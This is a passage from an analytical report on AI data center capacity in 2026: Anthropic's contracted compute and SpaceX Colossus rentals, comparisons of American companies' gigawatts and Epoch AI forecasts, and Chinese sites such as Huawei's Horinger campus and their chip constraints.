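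Before Anthropic's deal for the Nscale site, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for it in March 2026 and dropped out that summer, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. The planned power stayed with the site and went to the next company willing to pay for it, as happened with the Abilene expansion that OpenAI gave up.

### Why much of the 15 GW has no known address

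The Information put Anthropic's contracted total at 15 GW in October 2026. Better Data Center Project could tie 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that to particular sites, leaving 5.4 to 9.1 GW without a known location. Most of the capacity would arrive after 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on The Information, gives figures of 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028.

The three largest agreements, with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with AMD, probably explain most of the gap. Together they account for up to 10.5 GW, and their published terms specify amounts of computing but not the buildings that will house it. A cloud company normally decides which of its data centers will serve a customer, and it may not have built them yet. Anthropic and AMD had not chosen any data centers when they announced their deal. If the 15 GW includes both AMD's chips and the buildings that will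 house them, it also counts some capacity twice.

Some of the capacity may never arrive. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, and a second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $213.8 billion of the earlier total was for deals that one side could end or that depended on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, a building or permits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that only 2% of that $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027. The doubt is therefore mostly about later capacity. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Based on the price, this appears to be the Nueces County deal.

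Capacity counts as secured only if its location is known, so at most 9.6 GW of the 15 GW could qualify. Location matters even more for a training run, because a developer can't plan to link its chips without knowing where they will be.

### SpaceX as a landlord

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June 12, SpaceX's share prospectus described a larger rental of about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity.

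If the roughly 105,000 chips at Colossus 2 are GB200s, they would need about 220 MW of IT power. Adding Epoch AI's 278 MW for Colossus 1 gives roughly 0.5 GW. Anthropic therefore gained the equivalent of about a third of its estimated 2025 capacity in around two months. By comparison, SpaceXAI's 122-day build added only 140 MW.

Anthropic paid a large premium for the speed. It pays $15 billion a year for 0.5 GW, or about $30 billion per gigawatt annually. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that a cloud company earns between a third and two-fifths of that per gigawatt. Epoch AI also suspected a large premium.

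Anthropic and SpaceX expanded the rental between May and October. Anthropic expected its monthly payment to reach about $3.1 billion in December 2026, when SpaceX was due to deliver the last of the capacity. At the June price per megawatt, that would pay for 1.2 GW of IT power, about four-fifths of Epoch AI's late November estimate for the two sites combined. Only about a fifth would remain for SpaceX's other tenants and its own model training, so the added capacity probably costs more per megawatt or includes chips at other sites.

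SpaceX's other large tenant, Google, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, so it rents chips from SpaceX while renting its own to Anthropic. If the 110,000 chips Google rents from SpaceX are GB200s, they need about 0.3 GW of facility power.

Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models, is the smallest of the three tenants. It will pay $150 million a month through 2029, up to $6.3 billion in total, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

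| Tenant | Monthly payment | Term | When either side could first be out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms of June 2026 | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Into 2029 | April and May 2027, under two agreements |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | About April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Through 2029 | Probably on 90 days' notice, SpaceX's usual term |

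At full delivery, the three current agreements would bring SpaceX about $50 billion a year. The company needed the revenue because its AI business had lost $2.47 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It also kept competing in AI. SpaceX said in its May filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while also renting out capacity there.

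### Ninety days' notice

The monthly payments run into 2029, but either party can end the contracts much sooner. Under SpaceX's June prospectus, either party could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Under the October terms, either party can give notice from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. For Google's contract, either party can give notice after December 31, 2026.

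Musk wrote on May 28 that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had requested the short notice period. The next day the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of share sales, asked SpaceX about its decision not to file the agreements publicly. SpaceX replied that its business didn't depend on them. It said that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else because computing was scarce, or use it for its own models.

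SpaceX had a reason to play down the harm of a separation, because a company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends. Its dependence has since grown. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the claim that other tenants are available is plausible. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that in late November Musk described further demand from Google.

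A large training run takes about 90 days, so if SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice on the day a run started, Anthropic could just about finish it. Replacing the capacity would take much longer. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Without spare capacity elsewhere, Anthropic could be short of computing for 9 to 15 months after the notice period ended.

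### Is renting as good as owning?

A training run requires uninterrupted use of the chips for a few months, which a firm contract provides just as well as ownership does. Renting can also be much faster, and the supplier bears much of the cost of a delay, as at OpenAI's leased campuses. Owners also depend on others. Meta relies on Entergy to build gas plants for Hyperion, and SpaceX faces a lawsuit over its turbines in Mississippi.

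Suppliers also have reasons to keep a large tenant. Amazon has invested or promised up to $33 billion in Anthropic, so withholding computers would damage its own investment. Anthropic can also switch some work between suppliers. It uses four families of chips and has spent years on software that assigns jobs among them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Switching works best for inference and would not save a pretraining run that lost half a gigawatt of linked chips.

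A tenant is most exposed when computing is scarce. An owner has little reason to end a contract when it has idle machines, but in a shortage it can charge someone else more or keep the chips for its own models. If the owner ends the contract, the tenant has to look for a replacement in the same tight market. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year.

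A shortage of computing capacity can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this spending to the company's change from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million operating loss. The short-term capacity was only part of the cause, since Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

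Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs." A contract limits how far they can do that during its term. When the term ends, a supplier could raise the price or refuse to renew, and Anthropic would have no claim on the building or its grid connection.

Several of Anthropic's newer suppliers pose a different risk because they have less money and must borrow before they can build. On October 25, Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out existing capacity. But Anthropic also warns in its filing that contracted capacity could arrive late, shrink or never appear if its suppliers' financing fails.

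The length of the commitment therefore matters more than who owns the computers. Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon is close to ownership for any training run this decade, at least for the capacity Amazon has already built. The SpaceX capacity is comparable only until spring 2027. After that, Anthropic can rely on it for no more than 90 days at a time.

Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic, rather than SpaceX, to end the agreement, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. But either side can give notice before much of the replacement is due, and Anthropic would be in the weaker position if SpaceX did so first.

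### Anthropic's move toward its own data centers

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through a program called Anthropic Direct. Under the program, Anthropic leases data center space early and commits to the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings. The first such facility opened in 2026.

Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. But long building leases solve much of the renewal problem. Anthropic's leases for Broadcom equipment run for five years, while some of its power and data center agreements run for 20, so it can replace outdated chips and keep the same electricity.

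In exchange, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud supplier would otherwise carry. Some of the 20-year agreements require payments that rise each year, whether or not it uses the capacity. At planned sites with their own gas plants, Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no upper limit on the charges. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power contract. If demand for its models fell in the 2030s, Anthropic could let the chip leases expire, but it would still owe money for the buildings and the power.

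## What each American company has running, under construction and on order

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Anthropic uses them, so both companies can count the site. A fair comparison therefore has to separate owners from users.

### Totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

OpenAI has published the clearest record. It had 0.2 GW of computing capacity when 2023 ended, and that roughly tripled in each of the next two years, first to 0.6 GW and then to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI is 90% confident that these figures refer to IT power.

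OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW for the end of 2025, but this figure is less certain. It would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's own chips.

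SpaceX reported 1.0 GW of what its prospectus calls "compute power" on March 31, 2026. This figure may include cooling and other overheads, although the term sounds like IT power alone. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site at 490 MW of IT power a week later, and Colossus 1 adds 278 MW. The total of 768 MW would need about 1.1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, which is close to the reported figure.

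### The eight companies compared

The table combines these totals with estimates for individual sites, leases and power contracts. "Plant output" refers to contracts with power plants. Where an entry is "Not found", the company may still have published a figure.

Some of the announced figures are targets. Google and Meta each aimed to have 1 GW of AI computing running in central Ohio by the end of 2026, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. New Carlisle will eventually draw 2.2 GW, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Lorica's *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (2026) notes that the locations of Anthropic's gas generators were still undisclosed on December 1, so the generators are also in the announced column.

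| Company | Operating | Under construction | Contracted | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 3.4 GW IT, end of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI | Not found | 3.6 GW plant output, October 2026, Reuters | 1 GW in central Ohio by end of 2026, scale not stated, Measured AI |
| Microsoft | 636 MW IT at Fairwater Atlanta, November 2026, Epoch AI; probably shared with OpenAI; company total not found | Up to 2,263 MW IT at Fairwater Wisconsin, due 2028, estimated November 2026, Epoch AI | 835 MW plant output, September 2024, World Nuclear News | 900 MW facility beside Abilene, April 2026, Epoch AI |
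| Amazon | 1,037 MW IT at New Carlisle, November 2026, Epoch AI; shared with Anthropic; company total not found | 888 MW IT at New Carlisle, due 2028, estimated November 2026, Epoch AI; shared with Anthropic | Up to 3.8 GW plant output, September 2026, World Nuclear News | 2.2 GW in total at New Carlisle, scale not stated, November 2025, DataCenterNews; shared with Anthropic |
| Meta | About 1.8 GW IT, end of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI | 1,632 MW IT at Hyperion, due 2028, estimated November 2026, Epoch AI | 2.3 GW plant output for Hyperion, August 2025, S&P Global; 3.7 GW nuclear plant output, January 2026, World Nuclear News | 5 GW in total at Hyperion, scale not stated, March 2026, Entergy |
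| Oracle | 824 MW IT at Abilene, November 2026, Epoch AI; shared with OpenAI; company total not found | 3,150 MW IT at Shackelford County and Doña Ana, due 2028, estimated July and November 2026, Epoch AI; shared with OpenAI | 4.5 GW of leases, scale not stated, March 2026, Oracle; shared with OpenAI | Not found |
| SpaceX | 1,524 MW IT at Colossus 1 and 2, November 2026, Epoch AI; shared with Anthropic, Google and others | 285 MW IT at Colossus 2, due early 2027, estimated November 2026, Epoch AI | 150 MW facility for Colossus 1, November 2024, Tennessee Valley Authority | Not found |
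| OpenAI | 1.9 GW, probably IT, end of 2025, OpenAI; shared with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Oracle's two sites, listed above | More than 10 GW, scale not stated, April 2026; 3.2 GW facility in Georgia, July 2026; up to 8 GW IT in Ohio, August 2026; all from OpenAI | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027, scale not stated, May 2026, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW, probably IT, end of 2025, OpenAI's memo; shared with Amazon and Google | New Carlisle's expansion, listed above | 15 GW, scale not stated, October 2026, The Information; shared with its suppliers | 1.7 GW of generators, generator output, December 2026, Lorica |

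Adding all eight rows would count a lot of power twice. Of the 4,419 MW of IT power at the five largest sites in late November, only Meta's 676 MW at Prometheus belongs in a single row, so the other 85% would be counted at least twice. A total by owner should use only the first six rows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* follows the same rule, crediting rented computing to the cloud company.

The columns also overlap. New Carlisle's planned facility power is about 2.3 GW, so the announced 2.2 GW is almost certainly the capacity already listed as operating or under construction. The gas plants in Meta's contracted column will supply the Hyperion campus, which is listed in the column before it.

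The overlaps may also change. In July 2026 Anthropic was in early talks to lease a data center from Meta, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The lease would give Anthropic, a competitor, the use of some of Meta's capacity.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

The end-of-2025 totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly a year old. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. Known sites account for much less.

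OpenAI started 2026 with 1.9 GW. The Abilene data center then grew by 618 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, which OpenAI probably shares, grew by 315 MW. If OpenAI received both increases in full and kept all its other capacity, it would have about 2.8 GW.

Anthropic's known sites include New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, and Lake Mariner, a site with Google chips that grew from 42 MW to 210 MW on October 31, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Anthropic probably also uses an Amazon site in Mississippi, which had chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That implies around 270 MW of IT power at the efficiency of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Rentals from SpaceX add 0.5 GW at the June level, or about 1.2 GW if SpaceX delivers the full expansion in December. The total is 2.0–2.7 GW, or 2.5–3.2 GW if Anthropic keeps the roughly 0.5 GW it had elsewhere at the end of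 2025.

The outside forecasts could still be right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. If its power also tripled, OpenAI would have 5.7 GW. For each company, 2–3 GW of the forecast capacity either has no known location or does not exist yet. Some of it may be at sites that Epoch AI does not track or cannot link to a tenant.

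### Google's and Microsoft's scattered sites

The largest single sites are an even less complete guide to Google's and Microsoft's capacity. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power (20.4 GW of facility power), and the five largest account for only 28% of the IT power.

Google has no site in the top five. Its central Ohio cluster is spread over four campuses in three counties, one of them across the road from Meta's. Google linked nearby buildings to train Gemini 2.5, so having many separate sites does not rule out a large run, but it makes the capacity available to one run harder to estimate.

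Google's total has to be estimated from the number of chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million H100s and was running 3.42 million of them, with the rest still being delivered or installed. At the efficiency of Google's own chips and the Nvidia chips it buys, 3.42 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's range for the running chips implies 2.6 to 4.6 GW. The same method gives 1.8 GW for Meta, assuming its chips were about as efficient as OpenAI's.

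Microsoft reported 88 new data centers with its annual results in July 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026). That count cannot be converted into gigawatts, because one data center might have 5 MW of capacity and another 300 MW.

Microsoft is also a tenant. The developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta for it, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and Microsoft probably lets OpenAI use part of the site. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents some of them out again. Epoch AI identifies Microsoft as the customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A third company may be using the chips that CoreWeave owns and Microsoft rents.

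Microsoft's plans have also changed quickly. It dropped a letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia campus that, according to Forkast, covered up to 1.35 GW. A table of announced capacity would have listed 1.35 GW for Microsoft there in the spring and nothing by the autumn. Google was also in talks for space at the campus, according to *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026), but Anthropic got the first of the three buildings.

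### How much of a parent's computing reaches its AI lab

Google DeepMind can use only part of Google's 3.4 GW. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025, and expected slightly more than half to go there in 2026. Google Cloud uses that share to serve customers including Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, but also to run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses.

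Epoch AI makes a separate estimate for each half. It attributes 35% of the cloud half to DeepMind, and 57% of the half that Google uses internally:

DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

Epoch AI says its estimate involves significant guesswork and gives a range of 32–67%. Google has many other uses for the chips, including advertising, search, maps and translation. However, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, and DeepMind probably pays much less for each chip.

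Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, competes for chips with the large AI models that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those models support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to this core business. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 52% of Meta's running chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 33–81%. Its share may have grown since, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised it "industry-leading levels of compute".

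| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | About 1.6 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | About 1.1 GW |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | About 0.6 GW |

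The chip figures come from Epoch AI, and the power figures for the last lab and for the labs owned by Google and Meta are derived from them. Google owned almost three times as much computing as OpenAI rented, yet DeepMind may have had slightly less than OpenAI. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top four is uncertain. Together the five labs probably had less than half of the world's operating AI computing.

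Even for a lab that rents all its computing, it can be unclear what to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on capacity that could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's. Epoch AI leaves this out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for or control it. Anthropic does pay for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, of which it made up roughly 10% in 2025.

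A lab's share can also fall quickly. Until May 2026, SpaceXAI could use everything at Colossus 1 and 2. Epoch AI estimated that by mid-2026 it had about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents there, because Anthropic had rented Colossus 1. Google rented up to about 280,000 more from October, and Anthropic has since expanded its rental. SpaceX's 1.5 GW of IT power therefore overstates what its lab can use for the next Grok model.

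Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only these five labs. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, but Epoch AI considers their labs less advanced than Google's and Meta's and has not estimated how much computing they use.

### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its later estimates show how those forecasts turned out. The facility figures use Epoch AI's default peak PUEs, with 1.4 for Abilene. The dates for New Carlisle and Prometheus come from its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Meta Prometheus*.

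| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate of the date | IT power at that date | Facility power at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 910 MW | 1.09 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 946 MW | 1.32 GW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | None | 636 MW at full size | 0.76 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 | 868 MW | 1.04 GW |
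| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW |

Two of the five had passed 1 GW by the end of July, and a third had probably done so by early November. New Carlisle then had 1.24 GW, Colossus 2 had 1.32 GW, and Abilene had 1.15 GW if its last two buildings were running. Their delays of two to four months are within the six-month margin Epoch AI allows for most of its dates.

The shortfall in total power was smaller. The five sites had about 4.2 GW of facility power at the end of July, while the forecasts implied 5 GW or more. By late November they had about 5.7 GW, partly because Colossus 2 had grown to 1.7 GW. Epoch AI had also predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it reached 1.475 million.

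Fairwater Atlanta missed because it was smaller than expected. In June, Microsoft finished the four buildings that Epoch AI attributes to it, and Epoch AI projects no further growth. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but their tenant is unknown. The site could still have 1 GW of facility power if Epoch AI has underestimated its IT power by a third, which is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

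Meta's Prometheus site was delayed, mainly by problems with its electricity supply. Meta put up weatherproof tents there instead of ordinary buildings, and each set of six tents depends on a gas plant. Ten of the twelve northern tents had roofs by May, but a drone video from August 19 showed no turbines running at the gas plant for the first northern set. An infrared video from August 31 showed four of the six southern tents in use, while their plant was running at 69% of its 200 MW capacity.

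The November estimate of 676 MW assumes both plants reached full output by the end of the month, as scheduled. The last set of tents still needs a third gas plant, due in the third quarter of 2028. As recently as January 2026, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, but the November estimate is equivalent to only about 810 MW of facility power.

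Microsoft's largest campus, Fairwater Wisconsin, is also running late. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected it to be complete by September 2027, but now expects the second quarter of 2028.

This comparison largely tests Epoch AI's forecasts against its own later estimates. Some of those estimates rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that an Amazon building starts running about five months after its roof is finished. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The evidence for Colossus 2 is stronger because SpaceX's prospectus gives the number of chips and the power for each phase.

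### The search for 20–30 MW sites

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for much smaller sites. CNBC reported on September 18 that Anthropic had sought 20–30 MW of capacity in Britain and the Nordic countries. According to Li Jia's Chinese account of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”*, OpenAI was exploring similar projects in the Nordic countries, and both companies were in talks in the United States. Uko (2026) connects the search to delays at gigawatt projects in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*.

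Delays are a plausible reason. Jabez Tan of the data center research firm Structure Research said that getting a few megawatts at a site that already has power is often more practical than waiting for a large amount in one place. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Crusoe, which built Abilene, was also investing more in smaller data centers.

But the companies might want small sites even if every large campus were on time, because demand for inference is growing. The property firm JLL expects inference to grow from 9% of the world's data center workload in 2025 to 37% in 2030, while training falls from 14% to 13%. OpenAI told CNBC that it was building a varied portfolio because different work needs different infrastructure.

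These sites will do little for training directly. A 25 MW site has about as much power as the cluster that trained GPT-4, and a developer would need 33 of them to match Abilene's 824 MW. But moving users' requests to small sites can leave more of a large campus free for training.

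## Chinese developers and the Gulf campuses

The five largest AI sites, both operating and planned, are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's rankings. China and the Gulf states have the electricity to compete with them. Chips are harder for them to get, because American companies design the best ones and the US government controls who may import them.

### How much electricity China has

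According to Epoch AI, 30 GW of AI demand would equal 5% of the average electricity load in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in Britain. China's average load is therefore about 1,200 GW, twice America's.

China also uses a smaller share of its electricity for data centers than the United States does. The world's data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, 45% of it in the United States and 25% in China, according to International Energy Agency figures in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. That averages about 21 GW in the United States, or 3.6% of the country's average load, and 12 GW in China, or 1%.

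Much of the new capacity is in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap wind and solar power. Renewable power covers 90% of consumption at Alibaba Cloud's data center in the city of Ulanqab, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

### Huawei's Horinger campus

The best-documented large site in China is Huawei's campus in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Huawei is the country's biggest designer of AI chips. Few details about the campus are public, so Cottier and Bye (2026) worked from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

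The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, which suggests that they don't contain powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left them out. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment. Their combined capacity is 286 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's cooling model.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have colored "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026, and the fourth should open in December.

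Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a lower figure of 170 MW of operating IT power. This figure covers only the three running buildings and appears to be based on about 76% of their racks being in use, the reported rate for the district.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Horinger from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into service four months after a sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. SpaceX has since expanded Colossus 2, and by late November the figure was about 5.5%.

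### Computation per gigawatt

Horinger had nearly 14% of Colossus 2's power in late November, so its chips deliver much less computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) allow the same comparison for two other Chinese sites.

| Site | Chips | Operating IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
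| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab, October 2026 | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | Huawei 910C, 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, July 2026 | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 189 |

Horinger does about 40% as much computation per gigawatt as Colossus 2. A developer with Horinger's mix of chips would need about 2.5 GW of facility power to match the 1 GW run in the earlier example, which needs about 930,000 H100-equivalents.

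Alibaba's Zhangbei site does far worse because it uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. Its IT power is more than twice the 0.1 GW threshold, but it could do only 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% utilization, a little over a third of the estimate for Grok 3. On the same assumptions, Horinger could do 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, just short of Grok 3, and VNET Bayin could do 5.7 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Grok 4. Each result assumes that one developer has the whole site.

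### What is known of the other Chinese companies

Cottier and Bye searched widely for AI sites in China's main data center hubs and examined several of the top candidates closely. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET Bayin and a Huawei site in Wuhu, in eastern China.

VNET, a data center operator, says its Ulanqab campus is meant for large language models, including training them. Epoch AI thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but calls this speculative. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 700 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2027. That is close to the 769 MW of IT power equivalent to the 1 GW threshold, but with the same chips it would provide only about 40% of the computation.

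Alibaba operates the Zhangbei site and nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, but its megawatts in Ulanqab can't be calculated from its share of the buildings. Tencent's capacity is even harder to locate, since neither of the two sites comparable to Horinger has a known link to the company.

The three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are due to share a "data island" with Huawei in Wuhu, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Planners chose the location to serve users in nearby cities such as Shanghai, so much of the work there will be inference. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* also lists a 290 MW China Telecom project in Shanghai's Lin-gang district but gives no chip count.

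AI model developers are also getting their own sites. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the plan. Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT runs 8-bit operations at about half the speed of an H100 and needs nearly 1.8 kilowatts of IT power. On those figures, DeepSeek's cluster would need about 280 MW and have roughly the computing capacity Horinger has now.

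The largest claim concerns Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. In July 2026 Bloomberg cited one person who said Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The source did not give the location, cost or chip supplier. If the chips were Huawei 910Cs, filling the site would take between 475,000 and 665,000 of them, depending on whether the gigawatt is facility or IT power. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. The buildings may well exist, but Z.ai is unlikely to have enough chips to use a gigawatt.

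A similar doubt applies to the Envision Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, which opened in August 2026. Its builder, the Chinese energy company Envision, calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). Envision's 2 GW figure is planned capacity, and the campus could hold a million chips, more than Huawei produced in 2025.

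Outsiders cannot estimate China's total AI computing to within a factor of two, let alone divide it among companies. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year, or about 1.05 million H100s, well below the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using. But Tao also cites an Epoch AI estimate that China had about 15% of the world's AI computing. By Epoch AI's later count of chips, 15% of the world total at the end of 2025 would be about 3 million H100-equivalents.

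### Does electricity or chip supply limit China?

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's power build-out could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. One reason to agree is that a country with spare electricity can use less efficient chips. Chinese developers would need about 75 GW with Huawei's chips to match the computation that 30 GW provides with Nvidia's. That is 6% of China's average load, slightly more than the 5% of US average load that 30 GW represents.

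Spare electricity does not give Chinese developers more chips. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's capacity and too few for the 1 GW run. They would need under 2 GW of facility power, less than 0.2% of China's average load.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Export controls limit China's supply of it, which is one of the main obstacles to making more AI chips there. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia's chips will also do nine times as much computation per gigabyte of memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, the total computing power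 of the chips it made would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

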